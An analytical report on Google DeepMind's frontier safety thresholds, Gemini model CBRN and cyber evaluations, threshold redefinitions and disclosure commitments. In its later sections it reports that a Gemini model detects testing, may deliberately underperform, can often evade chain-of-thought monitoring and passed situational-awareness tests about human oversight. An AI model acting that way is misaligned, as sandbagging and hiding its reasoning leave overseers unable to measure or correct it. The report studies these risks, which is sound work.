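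The last row shows the opposite effect. Attackers with moderate resources start with a better chance of success, so doubling that chance is enough to reach the CCL. Including them could therefore make the new definition stricter than the old one, if enough of them would attempt an attack.

This approach depends on inputs that nobody knows well. Google DeepMind draws its estimates from published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgment, and calls them "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data. In the example, if the true chances in the second row were ten times higher, both with and without AI, the later model would add 40 expected deaths instead of 4. That would put it far above the CCL even though its abilities were the same.

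Google says it allows for this with a safety margin. If the evidence leaves open whether a model has reached a CCL, Google labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards accordingly. Deep Think had that status in August, and Google now describes the status as a regular outcome of an assessment.

### How Google resolved the question about Deep Think

The Gemini 3 Pro report of November 2025 is the earliest known publication of Google's final verdict on Deep Think. In it, Google DeepMind writes that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". The report doesn't describe the analysis, give any results or state when Google reached this conclusion.

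Google also doesn't specify which definition it used. The order of the sentences suggests the old one, because "under the updated FSF" appears only afterward, when Google discusses Gemini 3 Pro. This is still an inference. Google published the new definition between the two documents, so the analysis could have come before or after the change.

If Google applied the old definition, further evidence resolved the doubt and the redefinition played no part. If it applied the new one, Deep Think may have ended up below the CCL only because Google had redefined it.

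The verdict applies only to the CCL. Google did not withdraw its finding that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, and it has not reported whether the model would reach the new threshold. The August card has apparently not been revised either, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page still listed the card's last update as 1 August 2025 in mid-2026. Someone who reads only that card will conclude that the question is still open.

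### Gemini 3 Pro's CBRN results

Google ran its full CBRN tests on a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and did limited additional testing on the final one. On the multiple-choice tests, Google DeepMind reports statistically significant gains on LAB-Bench, including a notable improvement over Deep Think on the cloning questions, but no significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is closer to practical laboratory work. This pattern fits a model that has become more useful for research in general but no better at solving practical laboratory problems.

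The model's answers to the open-ended questions were generally accurate, but they contained little that wasn't already on the web and consistently lacked the detail that an attacker with low to medium resources would need. Google found some uplift, mostly saved time, but judged it too small to increase expected harm at severe scale.

For red-teaming, experts divided each attack scenario into stages and wrote a short summary of what someone could find out about each stage using only the internet. They then tried to get more than that from the model. They found minimal uplift in all four CBRN domains:

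- In the biological, chemical and radiological domains, the main benefit was saved time. The answers lacked actionable detail and correct sequences of steps.
- In the nuclear domain, the answers were generally accurate and actionable, but offered little beyond what was on the web.

These tests improved on the ones for Deep Think by giving the experts a written baseline for every stage and by including chemistry in the red-teaming. Google's own open-ended questions had left chemistry out in August. But a short summary is an imperfect substitute for a person searching the web. If it contains more than an untrained person would have found and understood, the comparison makes the model look less useful than it is.

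The outside testers reached similar conclusions. The chemistry and biology testers found that the model could save time for technically trained users, but that it was of minimal use to people with less training and sometimes made matters worse. The radiological and nuclear testers rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", the second of four grades from minimal to catastrophic. They considered its answers too incomplete, and too hard to act on, to provide significant uplift.

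The finding about trained users deserves more attention than Google gives it. Google could largely disregard these users under the old definition, but some of them presumably count as medium-resourced actors under the new one. Saved time also matters more to a capable group, which may be able to use it for further attempts. Google concluded that the time savings were not enough, but it didn't publish how large they were.

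Experts found "substantial uplift" in parts of an attack with Deep Think but, surprisingly, only "minimal uplift" with the standard Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that did better on LAB-Bench. Deep Think's parallel reasoning may have made it more useful for planning. The methods also differed. Fifteen experts estimated an attacker's chances with Deep Think, while the newer test compared answers with a written baseline.

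A third possible explanation is that safeguards held back some of Gemini 3 Pro's answers. In August, Google DeepMind stated that it had tested Deep Think without the new safeguards, but it makes no such statement about the CBRN tests of Gemini 3 Pro. If the model refused some questions during testing, the results would understate what an attacker could get by jailbreaking it.

### The laboratory trial

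Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is uncertain how well such tests predict real harm, especially where the work requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily write down. It therefore also considered preliminary results from a Panoplia Laboratories lab trial that the Frontier Model Forum co-funded and coordinated.

The trial randomly assigned novices to work with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone, and measured how well they did physical laboratory tasks related to a biological threat. Such evidence was rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers in July of that year and listed only one uplift trial with human participants, by Anthropic, and none by Google DeepMind. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, some with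 help from a Claude model without safeguards. That trial measured the quality of a written plan, so it couldn't show whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory.

Google gave no figures for the Panoplia trial and didn't name a publication. The trial is very probably the one with 153 novices that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, which also used models from mid-2025. Completion rates in that trial were 5.2 percent with AI and 6.6 percent without it.

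This supports Google's view that good answers don't easily turn into laboratory success, but the result is imprecise because so few people succeeded. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to 4 people with AI and 5 without. A rough calculation gives a 95 percent range in which AI could have cut the completion rate to about a fifth or almost tripled it. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large benefit for novices, but it can't rule out a doubling of the completion rate.

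There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on the trial when assessing Gemini 3 Pro. Google points out that it tested an older model, and the models Google mentions don't include Deep Think or Gemini 3 Pro. The trial also involved novices, so it provides little evidence about the medium-resourced actors Google had just added to the definition. The new definition also concerns rare events. A rise from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 could matter a great deal if the attack would kill enough people, but no trial with 153 participants could detect it.

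### Better calibration or a moved line

Google says the alert is missing because the updated framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". There is a good case for calibrating to harm. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind had said it was unclear how far the CCLs would translate into harm. A definition that does not account for how often attacks fail for reasons other than a lack of knowledge can overstate the danger of a knowledgeable model, and the laboratory trial suggests that such failures are common.

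The less charitable reading is that Google changed the threshold after one of its models had come close to it. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3*, relays a version of this criticism that he got from Gemini 3 itself. According to the model's answer, cautious language obscures the fact that Gemini 2.5 set off an alert, Google recalibrated, and Gemini 3 then didn't set it off. The answer describes the decision as "scientifically defensible but structurally risky". A language model has no special authority on its own developer, so the criticism has to be judged against the documents.

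Flynn and colleagues write that the new version incorporates lessons from applying the earlier ones, and Google had just had great difficulty deciding whether Deep Think met the old CBRN definition. That experience probably influenced the rewrite. But the timing doesn't show whether Google rewrote the definition because it was hard to apply or because it had become inconvenient.

Other evidence counts against the idea that Google simply wanted fewer alerts. Google made parts of both definitions stricter, and the cyber alert continued under the new framework. Google also launched Gemini 3 Pro with CBRN safeguards, even though its rules no longer required a response plan for that domain.

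Gemini 3 Pro might not have set off the old CBRN alert either. Google based that alert largely on the experts' finding of substantial uplift. If red-teaming really found only minimal uplift from Gemini 3 Pro, a main reason for the alert was gone. This is the best argument in Google's favor, although Google doesn't make it. The argument depends on the new tests being at least as sensitive as the old ones, which Google hasn't shown.

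Google could have settled much of the dispute by judging one model under both definitions. It already had Deep Think's test results, but it didn't report whether they would set off the new alert, or whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the old one. The accusation that Google moved the line therefore lacks direct proof, and readers who accept its claim of better calibration have to trust estimates they can't see. Google's principle seems sound, but it chose a poor time to change definitions without comparing them on the same model, because the last result under the old one had been so close.

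In his own comments, thezvi agrees that Google is relying on the model's lack of tacit knowledge, and thinks that this may protect the public for now. But he worries that Google has no good plan for noticing when models begin to supply that knowledge. He writes that Google assumes the change will be gradual and will show up in its tests.

Laboratory trials could detect it, and Google says it is investing in them, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results on mid-2025 models about three months after Gemini 3 Pro became available. The new definition may also delay a warning. In the invented example, a model could make attackers with few resources almost six times as likely to succeed before it set off the alert, and almost eleven times as likely before it reached the CCL. A test that responds to capability alone would warn earlier but raise more false alarms, which may be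 an acceptable trade-off for an early-warning system.

### What changed in April 2026

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) kept the wording of both uplift levels but raised their recommended security from Level 2 to a new "Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Examples include background checks for staff with sensitive access, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. Level 2 did not cover theft by insiders, so the change closes a gap in the written recommendations.

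Google also introduced a "tracked capability level" for CBRN, below the CCL. A model reaches this level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Before releasing such a model externally, Google has to judge that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. Google needs a safety case only for models that reach the CCL.

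This partly answers the criticism of the September change. A model that gives attackers real help, but adds too little expected harm to reach the CCL, can now trigger a formal assessment. The new level describes a danger that matters in itself, unlike an alert threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organization GovAI, welcomes the addition but criticizes Google for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell where either level begins. Google set no tracked level for cyber.

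In a smaller change, Google DeepMind may now respond to an alert by updating the alert threshold if the model is still far from the CCL and its risks remain acceptable. This is reasonable if the old threshold was too low, but it also means that Google could respond to an alert by making the next one harder to trigger.

The framework's new glossary describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the CCLs, whereas in 2025 Google had described them as "significantly below" the CCLs. The new phrase may be loose wording. If Google means it literally, the safety buffer has become much smaller and will work only if Google tests very often or its models improve slowly between tests.

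## Whether later Gemini models reached the levels

In June 2025, Google warned that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the cyber CCL within the next few months. Google reported no model at that level over the following year. In October 2026, it could not rule out that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was "approaching" the CCLs for cyber attacks and biological weapons.

| Model or statement | Date | Cyber Uplift Level 1 | CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
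|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Alert met; CCL not reached | Alert not met |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Alert met; CCL not reached | Alert not met |
| Google DeepMind executive, on its models so far | July 2026 | CCL not reached | CCL not reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Google cannot rule out that the model is approaching the CCL | The same, for biological risks |

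### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Gemini 3.1 Pro is an improved version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, and was again above the alert threshold and below the CCL.

The card gives no cyber scores. For details, it refers readers to the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had published three months earlier. The most important missing score is for the 13 end-to-end challenges, which simulate complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro had finished none of them but had solved 11 of the 12 older hard challenges, so only the end-to-end set had much room left to show progress. Without that score, an "increase" in cyber abilities could mean that the new model finished several of the 13 attacks, one, or none.

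Google did publish figures for machine learning R&D, which show a clear gain in programming. On RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks, the model's average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27 on a scale adjusted to human performance. In one task, it cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution ran in 94. These tasks don't test hacking, but they are relevant to it because building the malicious tool, which is largely programming, was the most common bottleneck in Google's survey of past attacks.

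Google also tested the model in Deep Think mode, which uses much more computation per answer. After accounting for the cost of that computation, Google DeepMind found that the model did considerably worse at cyber tasks in Deep Think mode than without it. For example, suppose an ordinary attempt at a challenge succeeds 2 percent of the time and a Deep Think attempt costs ten times as much. Fifty ordinary attempts would have a 64 percent chance of at least one success. The same money would pay for only 5 Deep Think attempts, each of which would have to succeed about 18 percent of the time to match that chance.

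Google found no sign of higher cyber capability in Deep Think mode, even when it allowed a lot of computation. The ordinary mode was therefore the main concern for cyber, even though an attacker with a large budget might not care about Deep Think's cost.

Google also tested the newer model for CBRN in Deep Think mode, which uses parallel reasoning, and it stayed below the alert threshold. This makes it less likely that Gemini 3 Pro didn't set off the CBRN alert because the standard model lacked the parallel reasoning of 2.5 Deep Think. The new definition and the changed test methods could still explain the missing alert.

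Google's description of the CBRN answers became more worrying between November and February. In November, its experts found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers on biological, chemical and radiological attacks lacked actionable detail. In February, Google wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro could provide "highly accurate and actionable information". Google placed the model below the CCL because it still offered nothing novel and no instructions complete enough for the critical stages of an attack.

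### From "not reached" to "cannot rule out"

In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that no Google model had yet reached a CCL. According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, she based this on tests Google runs throughout development. She added that if Google found a model reaching a CCL and lacked appropriate mitigations, "then we would not be launching". Her statement sounds firmer than the framework's language on alerts, although Google decides which mitigations are appropriate.

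King's statement is also the best evidence on the smaller and faster Flash models that Google had released by then. The safety-buffer rule can't show that they were below the cyber CCL, because Google's main models had been above the alert threshold since spring 2025. From then on, Google needed another reason to place each new model below the CCL, such as a test or a comparison with a stronger model.

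Gemini 3.8 Flash came later. Google described Argon as a "significant step up" over previous Gemini models in the areas its framework covers, which suggests that 3.8 Flash was further from the CCLs than Argon. This is weaker evidence about 3.8 Flash Cyber, because a version specialized for security work could be closer to Argon in security than in general ability.

Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the main conclusion from the report's summary, that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". "Unmitigated" means without the added safeguards. The thresholds include Cyber Uplift Level 1 and, for biological risks, CBRN Uplift Level 1.

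Google's word "approaching" is hard to interpret. It is weaker than the framework's label for unresolved cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL". Read literally, it adds little to an ordinary alert, since any model above an alert threshold may be approaching the CCL. But Google also says the cyber finding indicates "a potential for significant uplift of threat actors", which sounds more like a model that may already be at the CCL. thezvi takes the stronger reading, writing that capabilities have "potentially" crossed key thresholds.

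On the invented scale used earlier, with the alert at 60 and the CCL at 80, the literal reading would put Argon between 70 and 79, and the stronger reading would put it between 70 and 85. Google says it added mitigations in response to the change in capability, which would be sensible under either reading. The difference matters more for judging the alerts, because only the stronger reading means the safety buffer may be used up.

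The biological finding for Argon is more specific than the 2025 alert for 2.5 Deep Think, for which Google never disclosed the kind of weapon involved. Google also described Argon's uplift as "informational", meaning help with knowledge. That description doesn't establish how much of the knowledge an attacker could use in a laboratory, where novices in the Panoplia trial had gained no measurable benefit from older models.

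Argon's results may also understate its abilities. thezvi reports that the model detects that it is being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that the evidence on how much this affects its behavior is mixed. A model that detects a test could underperform, widening the gap between its measured and real abilities and reducing the safety buffer.

Early signs of this had appeared in February. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always passed three tests of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) that no earlier model could pass consistently. One of these tests concerned how often humans check on the model. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching a separate level for stealth and situational awareness. The CBRN assessment in Google's report includes a check for deliberate underperformance.

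Reviewers can look for such behavior in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. According to thezvi, Argon can often evade this monitoring when it has a reason to, but then does worse on hard tasks. That is somewhat reassuring for the cyber tests, because a model would have difficulty carrying out a demanding attack while hiding its reasoning, but less so for deliberately failing a test, which takes little effort.

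### Argon's restricted release

The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google gave Argon to a group of trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind program on 30 September, before a general launch. Paying API customers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan were to get access next. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before their release.

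According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that trusted defenders and Google's own teams would get Argon "without cyber guardrails" so that they could use its full abilities. For cyber tasks, these users therefore had something close to the model without mitigations that Google was worried about.

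This doesn't necessarily conflict with King's promise, because restricting access is a mitigation that reduces the number of people who could attempt an attack with the model. Axios had reported in July that Google's framework treats access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners as a "low-risk" restricted release, not a public deployment. That reasoning is sound as long as the trusted users stay trustworthy and keep their accounts secure, so a restricted release still needs monitoring. For example, if 500 organizations had access and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attacker taking over its account (both figures are invented), the chance of at least one takeover would be 39 percent a year.

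Defenders have good reason to want Argon. Kavukcuoglu said it can find, confirm and fix critical software flaws by itself. Google also says it used Argon to find a flaw, missed by other leading models, that exposed sensitive personal data in software used by hospitals worldwide. Attackers would value that ability just as much. The example comes from real software rather than a practice challenge, but it doesn't show that Argon could turn the flaw into a complete attack.

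For the wider release, Google said it had to strengthen its safeguards against misuse and prompt injection, its monitoring for misaligned behavior, and the isolated environments in which the model runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on 13 October, presented Google's approach to the model's safety and security. Dragan had earlier co-written the post that announced the 2025 redefinition of the levels, and Popa had co-written the study of attack costs behind the cyber benchmark.

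Google was also more open about its safeguards than it had been with Deep Think. According to thezvi's summary, they include several kinds of classifiers, probes of the model's internal activity, monitors that read its chain of thought, and YARA rules, which are text patterns that security teams normally use to recognize malware. Google kept the details vague to protect trade secrets.

### Why other companies' levels don't settle the matter

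OpenAI went further than Google in its statements about its own models. It began treating models as "High" in cyber in February 2026 and placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", a higher level, in September. It also applied the "High" label beyond its most powerful models. The safety card *GPT-5.5 Instant* describes that model as the first in OpenAI's Instant series to be treated as High in cybersecurity as well as in biology and chemistry.

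OpenAI and Google define their levels differently, so comparing which levels their models reached doesn't show that OpenAI's models had become dangerous while Google's had not, or that Google was hiding something. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) sets several definitions side by side. The last column of the table applies them to an imagined model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws but can't complete a whole attack.

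| Company | What a model has to do to reach the level | Would the imagined model reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Probably |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Probably, since new exploits are one of the examples given |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Depends on Google's estimate of the harm |
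| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish by itself | No, though it might reach Meta's separate level for new flaws |

The baselines also differ. Amazon counts only help beyond what other publicly available research and tools provide, while Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. If a competitor had already released an equally capable model, Amazon could conclude that its own model added little, but Google would still have to count all of its model's help when deciding whether it had reached the CCL.

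Companies also require different amounts of evidence before they apply a label. Suppose two companies each estimate a 30 percent chance that a model has reached the same level. If one applies the label at 20 percent as a precaution and the other waits until the chance exceeds 50 percent, they would publish opposite conclusions from the same estimate. The Frontier Model Forum lists how much evidence is needed as an open question, along with the meaning of "significant" uplift.

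Hindustan Times reports that Google's Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 68 percent on CWE-bench, which measures how well models fix security flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 percent. OpenAI considered GPT-6 Astra critical, so Argon's equal score is some reason to doubt that the companies' different labels reflect a large difference in ability. But the two models could differ more in exploiting flaws than in fixing them.

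Evidence from outside the companies suggests that the whole field was moving quickly. If the doubling time that the UK's AI Security Institute found for the length of cyber tasks models can complete is about four months, that length would have grown almost sevenfold in the eleven months between Gemini 3 Pro and the Argon report, for example from 3 hours to about 20. Google's end-to-end challenges are hard partly because they are long, so growth at this rate would make a score of 0 out of 13 outdated within a year.

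In September 2026, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, about two months before King said that no model had reached a CCL. The incident is compatible with King's statement, because the cyber CCL requires additional expected harm at severe scale, and getting into a company's systems may fall far short of that. The incident shows that a Gemini model's abilities weren't confined to simulated targets, but how much skill this took depends on how well the three companies had protected themselves.

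### Judging the June 2025 forecast

By Google's account, Gemini 3 Pro was still below the cyber CCL five months after the warning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below it after eight months. Google had said only that a revision might reach the level, which could mean a 10 percent chance or a 90 percent chance, so these results can't show whether its estimate was good.

Three months after making the forecast, Google replaced the tenfold cost standard with one based on expected harm. A later Gemini model could have met the old standard without reaching the new one, so the forecast can't be settled unless Google applies the old standard to its newer models.

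The next models stayed below the CCL, but that alone does not make the alert a false alarm, because progress continued. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the hard challenges, Gemini 3.1 Pro was stronger still, and Google then had doubts about Argon. The alert would have been misleading if progress had stalled soon afterward.

There is a fairly good case that the buffer worked for cyber, even if the warning came earlier than necessary. By Google's own account, its models were above the alert threshold and below the CCL for at least 16 months, from the tests on the March 2025 version of 2.5 Pro to King's statement. Google used that time to add safeguards and build harder tests.

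The length of that period is puzzling, though. On the invented scale, the fastest expected progress was 5 points a month, enough to cross the 20-point buffer in four months. Models that took more than 16 months to cross it would have gained less than 1.25 points a month on average. Yet the best score on the hard challenges had risen from 4 to 11 out of 12 in the first eight months. Either Google had set the alert very far below the CCL, or skill in these challenges adds little to real attacks, or the redefinition moved the CCL further away. Each explanation would lead to a different judgment of Google's thresholds, and outsiders can't tell which is right.

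The CBRN results are less orderly. After its doubts about Deep Think, Google found Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold in February 2026, but it had new doubts about Argon by October. If the literal reading is right, Google noticed the change before a model used up the buffer. If Argon has reached the CCL, Google's models went from below the alert threshold to the CCL in eight months or less. The public would then have heard of no CBRN alert under the new definition before Google had doubts about the CCL, although Google may have seen one in its internal tests.

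## What was published, when, and what was left out

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but didn't disclose the cyber alert until at least a month later. It was quicker with Deep Think, whose card came out on launch day.

| Date in 2025 | What Google published | What the public learned about the thresholds | Time since the model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a card | Nothing | – |
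| 16 April | First model card | That Google ran framework tests, but no results | 22 days |
| 28 April | Longer card | Detailed results, very probably including the cyber alert | 34 days |
| 9 May | Card covering the March and May versions | The cyber alert and the response plan | 45 days (March version), 3 days (May version) |
| June | Technical report on Gemini 2.5 | New scores and an account of the outside testing | About three months (March version) |
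| 1 August | Deep Think card | The CBRN alert and the doubt about the CCL | Same day |
| November | Gemini 3 Pro safety report | The cyber alert, no CBRN alert, and the verdict on Deep Think | Same month |

Google DeepMind dates the Gemini 3 Pro model card to 18 November, the day of the launch, but the separate safety report shows only the month.

### When the cyber alert became public

The 16 April card does not disclose the alert. It lists Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the tests Google DeepMind ran, but gives safety results only for tone, instruction following and content rules. It reports that the model broke content rules 3.6 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but not whether the model could help a hacker. The card doesn't mention outside testers. Google said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

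That report came twelve days later, as a longer version of the card. According to TIME, it was 17 pages long and described "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It very probably disclosed the alert, because the 9 May card reports the alert in its main text, which covers the March version, and adds the May results in separate updates. That main text therefore most likely dates from April. If the alert instead first appeared in the May card, the public waited 45 days to learn of it rather than 34.

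Google hasn't disclosed when it ran the tests that triggered the alert. If it had the result by 25 March, it released the model widely and withheld the warning for a month. If it didn't, it released the model before finishing its cyber tests.

The evidence is mixed on whether the framework tests were run before release. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that pre-release testing had included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and didn't mention the framework tests. The 16 April card includes them among the tests "held prior to release", although "release" could mean the mid-April preview version. The 9 May card no longer includes the words "prior to release". That may just be editing, but a date for the framework tests would have settled the question.

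Google could have released the model before finishing the tests without breaking its own rules, because the safety-buffer rule allowed it to rely on its earlier tests of Gemini 2.0.

The late disclosure probably did little direct harm, because Google placed the model below the CCL. It would have mattered much more with a model above that level.

### "Experimental" and "forthcoming"

The dispute over the missing model card became widely known on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in the Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google appeared to have broken its public promises. Google had told them a week earlier that more safety information and model cards were "forthcoming".

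On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a different explanation, calling the model an "experimental" release. She said Google makes such versions available in a limited way to collect feedback, and publishes a model card when the model launches for production use. She added that Google had already run safety tests.

This explanation would be reasonable for a trial with a few thousand developers but not for a wide release, because labeling a model experimental does not reduce the harm it can do. TIME reports that Google had opened the model to all of its free users days earlier, and puts their number in the hundreds of millions.

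Google might also have argued that a release labeled "experimental" wasn't general availability, and so didn't need a safety case even if the model had reached a CCL. Version 3.0 of the framework largely closed this gap.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, called the first card "meager" when it appeared (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He suspected that Google hadn't finished its tests or had a new policy of withholding the results until a model reached all users. Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate" and that it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family.

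Bankston worried that this policy would leave out specialized versions of a model, which can behave very differently from the original. Deep Think justified this worry because it belonged to the 2.5 family but raised a CBRN concern that 2.5 Pro had not. Google did better than its stated policy with Deep Think. In May, Google DeepMind said it was taking extra time to run more safety evaluations and consult experts, and it then published a separate card for the model.

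Other companies' safety reports were also late or brief. OpenAI published the report on its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, the same wait as for Google's first card. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had not published a safety report for it by late August.

### Did the delay break Google's commitments?

Google had made several relevant voluntary promises. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. According to the text quoted by Nolan and Kahn, the reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted", including those on dangerous capabilities where disclosure is responsible, and the results of adversarial testing of "the model's fitness for deployment".

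The promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google advertised the model as leading common benchmarks. The first card fell short because it had no results on dangerous capabilities. The longer card largely made up for that. The quoted passage sets no deadline, so Google can argue that it kept the promise late. That is a weak defense, because a report on whether a model is fit for deployment is most useful before people start using it.

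Google also committed to a G7 code of conduct in October 2023. The provision that Nolan and Kahn cite is less demanding. It covers capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The first card met most of it but didn't discuss inappropriate uses.

The Seoul summit commitments of May 2024 are the ones that critics cited most. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy. The most relevant paragraphs are these:

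- **Paragraph I:** Companies will assess a model's risks before deploying it, and should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- **Paragraph VII:** They will be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, unless the added risk or the loss of commercial secrets would outweigh the benefit to society.
- **Paragraph VIII:** They will explain "how, if at all", outside actors such as governments take part in assessing risks.

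The Seoul text doesn't mention model cards and sets no deadline for publishing test results. Its only publication deadline, the next AI summit in France, applies to the companies' safety frameworks. Press reports in August overstated the promise. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, wrote that the companies had promised to "publicly report" their risk assessments, and TIME wrote much the same. In the Seoul text, those words apply only to capabilities, limitations and uses. Risk assessments fall under the looser promise of transparency in paragraph VII.

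The late card was therefore not a clear breach of the Seoul text. Even the campaign group PauseAI, in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of paragraph I. But the critics could have relied more on paragraph VII, whose transparency commitment covers all risk assessment under paragraph I, including, where appropriate, assessment before and during training. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) examines these two commitments together. If companies owe the public some transparency about tests made during training, it's hard to see why results on a finished model should wait until a month after its release.

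The critics' case is strongest on Paragraph VIII. In April, Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether the British or American government AI testing institutes had evaluated the model, and got no answer. The longer card mentioned outside testers without naming them. According to PauseAI, none of the reports Google published through June made clear whether any government was involved.

Google finally answered in August, when it told TIME that it had shared 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute got the model only after the public release.

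For five months, Google didn't say clearly whether governments took part in testing its most capable model. Paragraph VIII's phrase "how, if at all" plainly covers that question, so on an ordinary reading Google wasn't keeping this commitment then. Google could reply that the paragraph concerns its testing process in general, which is a fair reason for not naming each model's testers.

Google's spokesperson told both outlets that its models undergo safety checks, including by UK AISI, "as part of our development process". The answer in August also weakens this more general assurance, because UK AISI's check of 2.5 Pro came too late to influence the decision to release the March version. Paragraph I allowed this, because it requires companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

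The text also gives home governments a special role in receiving information too sensitive to publish. It defines a company's home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. Sharing the model with a British institute therefore doesn't show that Google gave its home government anything. In the statements that Fortune and TIME reported, Google didn't say whether the American institute had tested 2.5 Pro.

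### The parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI called a protest for 30 June, and on 29 August it published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 British parliamentarians. The list of signatories in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) later grew to 63. It includes members of the House of Commons, peers, two bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

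The signatories called the release a "troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timeline for publishing safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests.

They wrote that only a "minimal" card had appeared, a month after the release, and didn't mention the fuller April card or the June technical report. They also left out both alerts, which Google had disclosed by then. The cyber alert would have strengthened their case, because the delay had kept that safety finding from the public.

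The request for names and dates was still a good one. The dates would have let readers check whether outside groups tested a model before its public release. Google responded that it was keeping its commitments, but its statement to the press set no timeline. Google DeepMind's November report on Gemini 3 Pro still refers to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell whether one group or several tested each kind of risk.

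### How the outside testing of 2.5 Pro worked

The outside groups that Google paid had black-box access to the May preview, which means they could send requests and read the answers but couldn't examine or change the model itself.

Black-box access is enough to learn what an ordinary user could get from the model. Switching off the safety filters brought the testers closer to the model's full ability but did not remove the refusals trained into it. Someone who stole the weights could train those refusals away, and black-box tests can't measure how much more help that person would get.

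Testing the May preview instead of an earlier version or the final one is a further weakness. By 6 May, the date in the preview's name, the public had been using 2.5 Pro for six weeks. The tests could still guide safeguards for the final model, but they came too late to inform the March release. They may also have missed some of the final version's ability. In Google's own tests, 2.5 Pro scored 4 out of 12 on the hard cyber challenges in the May card and 6 in the June report, although a different number of attempts could explain part of the rise.

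In the Deep Think card, Google DeepMind compares the program to "an external audit". The comparison is partly fair, because the groups in the program, like auditors, take money from the company they examine and choose their own methods. But a financial auditor signs an opinion that shareholders can read, while these groups are unnamed and report to Google, which decides what to tell the public.

The lack of published statements from the outside testers matters most when they disagree with the company. Google says its staff checked the outside findings on Gemini 3 Pro for consistency with its own and used them to help decide whether the model had reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). It concluded that the findings confirmed its approach. That may well be right, but a tester who disagreed had no published statement in which to say so. If each testing group had published one page, with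 dangerous details removed, readers could have judged for themselves whether the findings agreed.

Other companies have this problem too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) calls outside reviews across the industry "far from independent".

### Which omissions security can justify

Paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments is a sensible test of what Google withheld. Under it, a company may withhold information if publishing it would do more harm than good, but should still share it with trusted bodies such as its home government.

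| What is missing | Google's stated reason | Does security justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical cyber threshold | None | No |
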